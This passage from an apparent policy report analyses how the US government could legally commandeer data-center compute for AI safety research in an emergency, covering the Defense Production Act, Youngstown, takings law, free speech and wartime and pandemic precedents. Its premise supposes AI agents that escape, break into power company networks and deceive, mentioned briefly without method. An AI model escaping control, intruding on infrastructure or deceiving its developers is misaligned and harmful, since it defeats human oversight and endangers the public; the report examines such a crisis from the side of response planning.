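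The president could still use a memorandum to assign government supercomputers such as Venado to safety research the same day, within the limits of what Congress has funded, and to tell agencies to buy more computing time on the open market. He could also instruct Homeland Security and Commerce, before anything goes wrong, to prepare the determination and allocation plan that a set-aside requires.

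Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept classified drafts of orders and proclamations, known as presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign in a catastrophe. These could include a draft order for 100,000 chips. Preparing it in advance would save days of writing, but a judge would test it against the same statutes as an order written overnight. Cloud providers also couldn't point out practical mistakes in the draft if it were classified.

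### Comparing the powers

The last three columns of the table rate each power for a domestic AI emergency unless they say otherwise.

| Power | Trigger | Effect on compute | Halting | Taking | Redirecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title II | None, since it lapsed in 1953 | None unless Congress revives it | No | No | No |
| Military Selective Service Act | A company fails to fill an order for military articles | An agency runs the plant to make those articles | Poor | Poor | Poor |
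| Title 10 plant seizure | War or imminent war, and a refusal | An agency runs the plant for wartime needs | Only in war | Only in war | Possible in war |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war for wires; any national emergency for radio | Closes or controls network links | Partial, by cutting links | Links only | No |
| Eminent domain | A statute and money from Congress | Transfers a building or a lease, but probably not the chips | Slow | Good for buildings | Only if the statute covers chips |
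| Governors' powers | A declared state emergency | The state uses chips within its borders | Possible | Possible, for short periods | Possible but untested |
| National Emergencies Act | A presidential declaration | None on its own | Through other laws | Through other laws | Through other laws |
| IEEPA | A foreign threat and a foreign property interest | Blocks deals and may isolate equipment | Good against foreign threats, poor otherwise | Only from foreign attackers | Very doubtful |
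| Export controls | A Commerce rule or letter | Restricts foreign access to models and chips | Fast for released models, but legally uncertain | No | Only by bargaining over licenses |
| Presidential memoranda and draft orders | The president's signature | Assigns government compute and prepares other orders | Government systems only | No | Government compute only |

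## Limits set by the Constitution and the courts

A president who wants to redirect private compute needs a law that allows it, however serious the emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court set this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which struck down the government's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Even with such a law, a company could still argue that Congress never meant to grant so large a power, that the government owes it compensation, or that an order to train a model violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

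### The steel seizure

After months of failed negotiations, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued him.

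The government argued that a steel shortage would endanger the nation and that the president had inherent power to prevent one. It didn't rely on any statute. The DPA still included a power to requisition property at the time, but the government dismissed that procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Officials facing escaped AI agents might make the same objection to the allocation plan that Commerce has to write.

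The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Being commander in chief didn't entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Congress had also rejected emergency seizures as a way to settle strikes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947.

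Judges and lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, described three situations:

- The president acts with authorization from Congress, and his power is at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president is then in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events and on what Congress has tolerated.
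- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and his power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other ways to obtain industrial property, and Truman had used none of them.

An order for 100,000 chips under Title I of the DPA would fall in Jackson's first group. Jackson thought courts should give a seizure under a statute "the strongest of presumptions", and he warned against reading granted powers so narrowly that they can't adapt to changing times. His view would help the government argue that computing time counts as a service under the DPA, which dates from 1950.

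The same order would be much harder to defend if Title I had lapsed. The government could argue that Congress had merely missed a deadline, which would put the order in the zone of twilight. The company would answer that Congress chose the expiry date and left other seizure laws in force with strict conditions. The company probably has the better argument, because Jackson reasoned nearly the same way about steel. Sending officials to run a data center would be legally risky even while Title I was in force, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953.

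### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

Courts may also decide that a statute grants less power than the president claims, and the major questions doctrine makes them more skeptical of claims to the most significant powers. In the most recent major case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs 6–3 on February 20, 2026. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" imports but doesn't mention tariffs or duties.

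Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett were the only members of the six-justice majority who relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

Roberts gave several reasons for skepticism. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half century. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it says so explicitly and usually limits the rate, duration or procedure. Tariffs are also taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government had claimed that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

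The government had also asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". In an AI crisis, the government would almost certainly use the same argument for reading the DPA broadly, and these three justices have already rejected that argument.

The major questions doctrine may have come out of the tariff case weaker. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) finds no sign that Roberts would have decided differently without the doctrine, and notes that Barrett now describes her version as ordinary statutory interpretation. But support for the doctrine extends beyond three votes, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace it in different ways. Del Terzo's *Article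 I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) considers its future far from settled.

### Whether the DPA is clear enough

The government's best argument is that section 101 of the DPA expressly lets the president allocate companies' services and facilities and require companies to accept contracts, whereas IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs. As Rozenshtein points out, Congress clearly authorized some kinds of compulsion. The DPA also has the sort of limits that Roberts looked for, including an expiry date and a requirement that the president make a special finding before controlling the civilian market.

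The relatively small sum involved also helps the government's case. At $2 per chip-hour, the order for 100,000 chips would cost $432 million. That is about a thousandth of the $430 billion in student loans at stake in a 2023 major questions case, and less than 1% of the nearly $50 billion at stake in the Court's 2021 ruling on an eviction ban. A bigger order could lose this advantage, since five million chips for a year would cost about $88 billion at the same price.

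A company would reply that an order's political significance doesn't depend only on its price. Taking control of the leading AI laboratories' research would be a momentous step, and presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Section 101 also has no provision for choosing which experiments a company runs. The further an order goes beyond renting existing chips, the more it looks like the government is suddenly claiming a large new power under an old law.

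The company could also dispute that safety research is part of the national defense. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) reads the DPA as a law for tangible supply crises. She argues that President Biden exceeded it when he required AI companies to report on their models, partly because he was addressing speculative future threats. She also objects to President Trump's use of the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and to Biden's use of it to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

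But even Mehra accepts that national defense includes protecting vital computer systems, and she cites cyberattacks on power grids as an example of a national security threat. If AI agents had already broken into power companies, research on stopping them would fit her reading fairly well, but research prompted only by a worrying laboratory result would not.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies will need new legislation before they can restrict the release of AI models, because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law. But that conclusion is about a permanent licensing system, and the paper allows that emergency powers might permit restrictions in a true emergency. A 90-day order is a much smaller claim of power than a permanent licensing system.

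The government might try to avoid the major questions doctrine by invoking national security. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh wanted an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts's answer in the Court's opinion relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power to impose tariffs in peacetime, which left some room for an exception for other powers. But an American company's accident with its own model is hardly foreign affairs. An order to rent 100,000 chips would probably survive the doctrine because the statutory text is so direct, while an order to reorganize the whole industry's research probably wouldn't.

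### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A rated order rarely raises this problem, because it is a purchase. The provider sells computing time on its regular terms, and Commerce's rules prohibit it from charging more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

It is less clear whether the government must pay for allocation orders, since section 101 doesn't mention payment. If the government only stops an activity, it may owe nothing. In 1942, the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines so that the country could concentrate on the war. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the closure wasn't a taking. By the same reasoning, the government could probably halt a dangerous training run without paying for the idle chips.

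The government may owe compensation once it puts a company's chips to use. During the First World War, it requisitioned electricity generated at Niagara Falls and let the power company deliver it to private firms doing war work. A paper company that had leased some of the power lost it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) that the government owed compensation, even though the electricity had gone to other private companies. The government could likewise owe compensation if it gave one company's chips to another company's safety team.

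The clearest case of a taking is when the government takes control of a business. In 1943, the government seized most of the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike. It kept the existing managers in place to run them, flew American flags at the mines, and put up signs that read "United States Property!" One mine owner sued, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951, reproduced by FindLaw), all nine justices agreed that this was a taking.

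The justices disagreed about who should bear the mine's losses. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 under government control, and a lower court had awarded it only $2,241.26, the part caused by the government's decisions. Four justices thought that a government running a business should keep the profits and bear the losses. Justice Reed would have paid only for losses the government caused, and the other four would have paid nothing. Reed's vote created a majority for upholding the award. If officials used a data center only for safety research, its losses would result almost entirely from their decisions, so the owner could recover something even under Reed's view.

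### The price of 216 million chip-hours

The basic calculation multiplies the chip-hours by the rental price:

216 million chip-hours × $2 = $432 million

216 million chip-hours × $3 = $648 million

Both prices are assumptions, and an actual order would use the market price for that type of chip at the time. Each 10-cent increase in the hourly price adds $21.6 million. The newer B300 chips would cost more, since each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If their price were proportionally higher, at $5 an hour instead of $2, the bill would reach $1.08 billion.

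The price for a sudden 90-day takeover should usually be higher than in a long contract. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the Army took about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse for roughly a year. General Motors held a 20-year lease on the space and used it for car parts. A jury awarded the company $38,597.86, based on the rent for empty space, but the company said it had spent more than $46,000 on moving out and lost over $31,000 in fixtures and equipment.

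The U.S. Supreme Court held that compensation should be based on the rent an existing tenant would charge a temporary occupier. That rent would reflect the cost of moving out, and the government had to pay separately for damaged fixtures. For a data center, the ruling suggests a price that includes the cost of saving a training run and restarting it 90 days later. Compensation doesn't cover general harm to the company's business.

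A business may recover more if the government takes all of it rather than part of it. In November 1942, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, initially until the following June, with the option to renew each year. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the owner sought compensation for its "trade routes", which FindLaw explains meant its customer lists and its hold on those customers' business. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed payment for such a loss if it could be demonstrated. A small cloud provider that lost its only data center could make the same claim, but Oracle would have a harder time doing so if it lost a tenth of one campus.

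The $432 million covers only the use of the chips, which leaves out several other losses:

| Loss outside the $432 million | Who could recover it |
|---|---|
| Saving and restarting interrupted work | The occupier, through a higher rental price, if there is a taking |
| Damage to equipment | The owner, if there is a taking |
| Customers who never return | The provider, but probably only if it loses its whole business |
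| The extra cost of replacement chips | Usually nobody |
| A developer's delayed product | Almost certainly nobody |

### Customers who lose their chips

A provider that gives the government priority may have to break its promises to other customers. Section 707 of the DPA protects it from liability for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. A cloud provider can therefore obey a legally doubtful order without risking a large claim from OpenAI or another customer.

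The liability protection in section 707 of the Defense Production Act wouldn't excuse a provider that used an order as an opportunity to delay customers the order didn't affect. It also doesn't require the government to cover a company's legal bills or settlements. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gave manufacturers of Agent Orange a defense to liability, but no right to be reimbursed for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

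The displaced customers usually can't recover from the government either. In 1917, a company called Omnia held a contract to buy steel plate from a Pittsburgh manufacturer at less than the market price. Before any deliveries, the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire production. Omnia lost a very valuable bargain, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) that the government had frustrated the contract, not taken it, and so owed no compensation.

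Suppose customers had reserved all 100,000 chips at $2 an hour and had to pay $3 for replacements. They would lose $216 million and have no claim against the provider or the government. If no replacements were available, a startup might run out of money while it waited. Congress could compensate these customers, but the Constitution probably wouldn't require it.

OpenAI's position at Abilene would depend on its contract with Oracle. If it had a right to particular machines, it could compare itself to the paper company that leased power at Niagara. If it had bought computing time that Oracle could supply from anywhere, its position would be closer to Omnia's.

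The government could also end up owing OpenAI money if it took over OpenAI's contract with Oracle to get a low price. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), officials had taken a customer's place in a shipbuilding contract. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the customer's rights and owed their full value. Placing a new rated order with Oracle would avoid this debt, but would leave OpenAI with the loss.

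### Forced training and free speech

A cloud provider would have almost no First Amendment case against an order to rent out its chips. Mark and Scher consider hardware to be outside the amendment's scope. The First Amendment issue becomes serious when the government tells a developer how to train a model.

A developer could argue that training a model is like editing, because its staff decide which questions the model should answer, what tone it should take and what it should refuse to do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), as Rozenshtein notes, the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that principle goes. The developer could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court ruled that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding websites that contradicted her beliefs. The developer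 would say that, by the same reasoning, the government can't compel it to create a model with values it rejects.

The government would answer that it is regulating how a machine works. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a researcher challenged a licensing requirement for his encryption software, and the district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, according to Mark and Scher, the judges distinguished code that people read from object code, which only instructs a computer. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, since the weights communicate with a machine. But *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, and forced retraining would also require employees to write instructions and training examples, which are closer to ordinary speech than the weights are.

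The government's case would be strongest if it ordered a change in what the model does rather than the opinions it expresses. Training a model not to break into hospital networks is mainly about conduct, whereas training it to give approved answers about the president would plainly be about speech. Many safety methods fall between the two, because a developer might use written principles about honesty or obedience to change a model's behavior in every conversation.

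Even if retraining counts as speech, an emergency could justify a narrow order. The government would have to show that its method was likely to work and that a less intrusive step, such as switching the model off, wouldn't be enough. This would be difficult to show for experimental methods. The government could avoid most of the dispute by paying a willing contractor to develop those methods on an open model.

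The Constitution also limits the government's power to keep the research secret. Mark and Scher argue that a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might meet that standard for a technique that disables every model's safeguards, but not for a routine method for making models more honest. Researchers who join the program voluntarily could agree to confidentiality terms in their contracts, and those terms would be much easier to defend than a ban.

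Officials also cannot choose a company because of its opinions, as the government's loss to Anthropic in California showed. If the only compute order went to a company that had just criticized the president, the company would claim that the order was a punishment, so Commerce should record how it compared the available providers before choosing one.

### How quickly a court can stop an order

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but a final ruling takes longer. The steel case moved exceptionally fast. The district court blocked the seizure on April 30, 22 days after it began, but an appeals court suspended that decision the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard arguments on May 12 and ruled on June 2, 55 days after Truman's order.

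On the same timetable, an order for 100,000 chips would have used 132 million of its 216 million chip-hours before the final ruling. The tariff case took far longer. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but the government had collected more than $200 billion by the time the Supreme Court ruled, according to The Regulatory Review. The government can't return computing time it has already used the way it can refund a tariff.

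To stop an order quickly, a company generally has to show that it will suffer harm money can't repair. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies could claim compensation later. The U.S. Supreme Court wasn't persuaded, partly because earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. The damage from seizing a working business is also hard to measure.

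A provider that receives full payment for every chip-hour would struggle to meet this test. A developer that has to interrupt a frontier training run could more plausibly argue that it would lose its place to a rival and that nobody can calculate the loss. The government can therefore make an order harder to block by paying promptly and, unless a particular run is the source of the danger, by using chips from less sensitive work.

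Most companies would probably comply under protest, as the steel companies did. Willful disobedience is a crime, while section 707 protects a company that obeys an order that turns out to be unlawful. The company also gets paid under a rated order and can continue to challenge it in court. Compliance is riskier when it can't be undone. A provider gets its chips back after 90 days, but a developer that hands over its weights can't be sure that every copy will come back. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to ask a judge to intervene before it complies.

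## Precedents from wartime and pandemic mobilization

The US government has never ordered a company to turn its chips over to safety research, so the best evidence of how such an order would work comes from earlier emergencies. In the world wars and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials rationed scarce materials, directed urgent research, took over businesses and required companies to fill government orders first. Most of these programs dealt with physical goods, so some of their lessons apply to compute much better than others.

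### When every order has top priority

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order on January 16, 1942, less than six weeks after Pearl Harbor. Its chairman, the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, could set priorities and allocate materials and factories under powers that Congress had given the president. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996), the board could also compel any producer to accept a war order and requisition any property it needed. Because everyone knew about these powers, the board seldom had to use them fully. Nelson mostly ordered companies to stop making less important goods.

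One of his first orders ended car production, and the last car left the assembly line on February 10. The industry then made more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80% of its tanks and tank parts. But factories took a long time to convert or build. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached full production only in 1944. A data center, by contrast, could switch chips from a training run to a safety experiment within days, without moving any hardware.

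Nelson inherited a priority system that was already failing. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes a system in which officials rated each contract, with A-1 at the top, and manufacturers had to complete higher-rated contracts first. An official who gave everything an A-1 rating couldn't be blamed for a delay, so many did. Contractors then put A-1 ratings on their own orders to suppliers. In November 1941, the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added new ratings above those. An A-1 rating had become a "hunting license" that let a manufacturer look for materials but didn't guarantee them.

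The government had ordered more than the country could make, so better ratings couldn't have fixed the problem. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, puts the military programs for 1942 at about $60 billion, compared with an estimated capacity of about $40 billion. Industry produced 10% more than the estimate but still fell far short of the programs. That summer and fall, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out. Meanwhile, some shipyards were holding steel they couldn't use for 18 months, although the Navy urgently needed escort ships.

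The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose Commerce reserves 100,000 chips, and Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Energy Department each place a DX order for 50,000 of them. Demand would be 1.5 times supply, the same ratio as in 1942. Because all three orders would carry the top rating, the provider couldn't use the ratings to decide which agency should get less, and somebody would have to divide the chips among them.

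### Rationing under the Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board's answer was the Controlled Materials Plan, which it announced in November 1942. The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminum in four steps:

- Each agency, such as the Army or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programs needed.
- The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a share.
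- The agency cut its programs to fit and divided its share among its main contractors, who passed portions on to their suppliers.
- Each portion carried a number that worked as a ration ticket when a company ordered metal from a mill.

Seven agencies took part under the original plan. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

Many historians credit the plan with rescuing war production, since munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used to agree but changed their minds after examining monthly figures. The plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. By then the metals weren't very scarce. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93.2% of their carbon steel to contractors, which suggests that the ration tickets weren't worth much. Landon-Lane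 and Rockoff think output rose when it did because new factories took time to build, and that the market did much of the coordination.

The monthly figures are strong evidence, but they don't show that rationing would be useless for compute. The shortage eased in 1943 because supply grew. Few new data centers could be built during a 90-day order, so how officials divide the existing chips would matter more. The plan took eight months to become compulsory, partly because the board struggled to find experienced staff. That is far too slow for an AI emergency, but the plan had to track three metals through tens of thousands of companies. Rationing chip-hours at one site would be much simpler, because the provider's software already controls which jobs run.

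Rationing one input also doesn't guarantee the others. In some quarters there could be enough steel for every planned ship but too few valves or motors, so the board had to start scheduling components as well. Similarly, a safety program could have all its chips but no access to the model it needs to study.

Agencies also learned to ask for too much. In the last quarter of 1943, their stated needs for carbon steel exceeded the expected supply by 27.5%. The War Production Board could check such requests against a bill of materials, which listed how much metal went into each product. Its *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gave detailed instructions for these lists. A research team could submit a similar list of experiments, but the first result may make the rest of the list pointless. Officials would therefore do better to divide compute every week or two, rather than every quarter as the board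 did with metals.

The war effort displaced much civilian production. Gropman notes that Nelson's 1942 orders ended production of more than 400 civilian products that used iron and steel, and that many small firms went bankrupt because they couldn't get materials. Yet total consumer spending rose, even after adjusting for inflation. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* explains that nearly all the war output came from economic growth and cuts to civilian investment. A 90-day compute order couldn't rely on growth, so almost all of its chips would come from existing customers or idle capacity.

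### Penicillin

The wartime penicillin program is an encouraging precedent for directed research. In 1941, British scientists who could make only tiny amounts of the drug brought their work to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Researchers there found that corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, greatly increased the yield. They also found a more productive strain of the mold on a cantaloupe. Drug companies then learned to grow the mold in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles.

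The War Production Board took charge of expanding penicillin production in 1943. It considered more than 175 companies and chose 21, which received priority for building materials and equipment. The board also used its allocation power to decide who got the drug. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The military took most of the early supply, so civilian patients competed for the small remainder until production caught up with demand.

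Companies had good reasons to cooperate. They could expect a large market after the war, and several had started work before the board got involved. The government mainly gave them materials and helped them share what they learned.

Researchers could also measure progress easily by testing how much penicillin each strain produced, then keep the best one and try again. This resembles the safety problems on which Chen and colleagues' agents did well, so a government could reasonably hope for a similar result with a failure that somebody already knew how to test for.

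But even with a clear goal, officials couldn't tell which approach would work. Alongside the fermentation program, the American and British governments backed a huge effort to make penicillin chemically, which many chemists expected to replace fermentation. The effort produced no practical method during the war, and nobody achieved a planned chemical synthesis until 1957. If the governments had funded only chemical synthesis, the Allies would have had very little penicillin. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's advice to pursue several safety agendas at once.

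### The Manhattan Project's priority rating

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much a priority rating can help research. General Leslie Groves took over the project on September 17, 1942, and secured a better rating within two days, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *Groves takes command* recounts that the head of the War Production Board at first refused, but gave in when Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be canceled for lack of the board's support.

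The Manhattan Project as a whole never held the highest priority rating, AAA, although people often describe it as having top priority. Groves's staff could assign AAA to individual orders when they could justify it. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's own history, records that the overall rating was AA-3 in July 1942, rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. Officials kept the overall rating similar to those of other war construction to avoid attracting attention. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, Conant, a chemist who helped lead the project, called getting the AAA rating one of the project's turning points.

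An AI safety program could use DX ratings in the same way. Most of its experiments could run under ordinary DO orders, and officials could save the DX rating for an urgent experiment that another agency's order would otherwise delay. Limiting DX ratings would also help prevent the inflation that ruined the A-1 rating.

Priority couldn't make up for a physical shortage. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent the Manhattan Project more than 14,000 tons of silver to use in its electromagnets instead. Priority also wasn't enough on its own. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) reports that Japan's atomic research lost out as materials grew scarcer, but that Germany's failed partly because its government never formed a coherent strategy.

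The American project cost about $2 billion and took nearly three years from Groves's appointment to the first test in July 1945. It produced the bomb used in that test and the two dropped on Japan. That timeline is a slightly unfair standard for judging whether a 90-day order is long enough, because most of the money went into building and running enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State, whereas an AI program would start with its machines already working.

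Manhattan Project scientists couldn't plan their research in advance. Conant's committee had recommended pursuing every possible method of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would succeed. In 1944, researchers at Los Alamos discovered that their plutonium wouldn't work in the planned bomb design, so they reorganized the laboratory around a much harder one. The government could order a thousand tanks from a finished design, but no such design existed for the plutonium bomb in 1942, and none exists now for fixing deceptive AI models.

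The Manhattan Project also needed people to join willingly. Groves originally wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become Army officers, but he dropped the plan after leading physicists objected, and they worked as civilians for the University of California. DuPont, which had been reluctant to join, built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Most of these people believed they were racing Nazi Germany. Researchers at a frontier developer might feel similar urgency about a model that had escaped, but they might not if they thought the government was exaggerating the danger or using it to help a rival.

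### Railroads and seized factories

The government had more trouble with businesses it took over entirely. According to a history published by the U.S. Army, Army purchasing offices competed with each other for supplies during the First World War and caused congestion that almost paralyzed the war effort. Loaded freight cars piled up near the eastern ports. President Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, 1917, under a 1916 law that let him seize transportation systems in wartime.

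Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became director general of the railroads. In 1918 he relieved the companies' presidents of their operating duties and appointed federal managers, though most were experienced railroad executives. The managers shared equipment between companies and sent freight by the most convenient route, regardless of who owned the tracks. To free up capacity, they cut passenger services and ended shippers' right to choose a route. The congestion eased within months.

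During the takeover, Congress guaranteed the railroad owners their average operating income from the three years before July 1917, while wages and other costs rose quickly. The government lost more than $1 billion. It returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, nearly 16 months after the fighting ended.

Running the railroads as one system helped because the companies had been getting in each other's way. Unified control might also help AI safety research if several developers were separately studying the same failure. But the government could get much of that benefit by having them share results and models, without taking over their data centers. A single 100,000-chip cluster also has only one operator, so there would be little to unify within it.

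Around 1915, a study by the Army War College proposed letting the president order goods at a fair price and seize an industry only if it didn't comply, according to Financial History (2017). During the Second World War, the government seized several dozen businesses, but usually to settle a labor dispute and resume the same work. Roosevelt relied at first on his powers as commander in chief and on the draft law. In 1943, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which expressly let him seize plants where strikes threatened war production.

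One of the most successful government seizures was of North American Aviation's aircraft plant near Los Angeles in June 1941. Soldiers broke up the picket line, the workers returned, and the existing managers kept running the plant under an Army officer's supervision. The Army gave the plant back in about three weeks.

Wartime seizures were harder to carry out when the resistance came from a company's managers. In 1942, the S. A. Woods Machine Company in Boston refused to follow a labor ruling, and the Army brought in another manufacturer to run its plant. In 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office. The Army took over more of Montgomery Ward's operations that December, but the company's executives refused to cooperate, which made the business difficult to run.

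A government that seized a data center would probably depend on its existing engineers in the same way. If the engineers cooperated, the takeover could go smoothly, but a rated order would probably have worked too. If they didn't, another cloud company could perhaps operate the data center, but replacing the researchers who understood a particular model would be much harder. The wartime seizures also restarted work that people already knew how to do, while staff in a safety program would have to do something new.

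### Ventilators and vaccines

The pandemic brought the widest use of the DPA since the Korean War, according to Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*. Priority ratings themselves were nothing new. Federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million of them between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, mostly for routine military purchases, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found. Only a small number were for the pandemic. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counted 73 between March 2020 and September 2021:

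| Rated contracts and orders | Number |
|---|---|
| Medical supplies, such as ventilators and N95 respirators | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes and vials | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 17 |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 |

The ventilator program moved quickly. On March 27, 2020, President Trump told the health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts. GM was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer that had a working design. GM signed a contract for 30,000 on April 8, shipped the first ones that month and finished around the end of August. Officials told GAO that by September, manufacturers, including GM, had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on priority-rated orders. Hospitals needed fewer than officials had feared, so many went into the national stockpile.

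The ventilator order to General Motors is the pandemic precedent closest to a rated order for computing time. The government wanted a known product that it could count and set a delivery date for. But it got the ventilators quickly because a company had a design ready and wanted to help. General Motors still needed weeks to set up a production line, a step a cloud provider wouldn't need.

Priority ratings helped less when several companies needed the same scarce material. Ventilators and N95 respirators both use meltblown fabric, and an official told GAO that more than ten companies with ratings were trying to buy it at once. The same problem had occurred on a larger scale in 1941. Health officials helped the companies find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. FreightWaves reported that vaccine manufacturers also sometimes waited weeks for critical ingredients despite their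 ratings.

Supplies became plentiful mainly when factories expanded. American production of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021, helped by government and private investment. The government also spent more than $18 billion developing and buying vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes how the program backed several different vaccines and how its rated contracts helped manufacturers produce hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021. Like the penicillin researchers, vaccine developers had a clear test of success, in their case a clinical trial.

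The agencies using these powers had little experience with them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's DPA office had four full-time employees at the start and borrowed 26 more, many of whom needed training. Commerce has more practice with rated orders, but few of those orders involve choosing AI experiments, so it would need to find technical staff before an emergency. For pandemic research that needed computers, the government relied on a consortium whose members volunteered supercomputer time, and didn't compel anyone to provide it.

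### The shortage of Tepezza

The vaccine program also displaced other medicines. Horizon Therapeutics relied on a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to prepare Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and sometimes threatens sight. In December 2020, Horizon warned of a shortage because the government had directed Catalent under the DPA to work on COVID-19 vaccines instead, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages of some drugs*. Supplies didn't resume until spring 2021.

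A lawyer for Operation Warp Speed had told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the program approved ratings only after fully understanding their second- and third-order effects. Officials therefore either missed the effect on Tepezza or accepted it. Saving more people from COVID-19 could justify some delay to other treatments, but this shortage may have been unnecessary. *Applying the Defense Production Act to Pharmaceuticals* (Smith 2021) cites an investor's claim that a few hours at the plant would have been enough to meet demand. Investors in Horizon had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the disease is rare and patients needed few doses.

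A compute order could do similar damage to a hospital or a small drug company that rents a few hundred chips. This harm would be easier to avoid than it was at Catalent, because a provider can move a small job to other machines or run it between experiments. Commerce could leave 1% of the reservation for urgent outside uses, which would take 1,000 chips from the safety program, or 2.16 million chip-hours over the 90 days. The provider would have to ask its customers in advance which jobs couldn't wait, and somebody would have to check their answers, since every customer would have a reason to call its work urgent.

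## Carrying out an order inside a data center and a laboratory

A company can stop work on a cluster within minutes, but starting safety research there takes much longer because somebody has to supply a model, a secure place to run it and people who understand both. Before the order's first experiment, somebody also has to ask customers which jobs can't wait.

### Who receives the order

At Stargate Abilene, three companies would have to act. Oracle, which owns the chips, would receive the set-aside and place a rated order with the building's operator, which controls the power, cooling and doors. OpenAI, the tenant, would receive a separate order for access to a model and would also need a warning that it was about to lose use of the chips.

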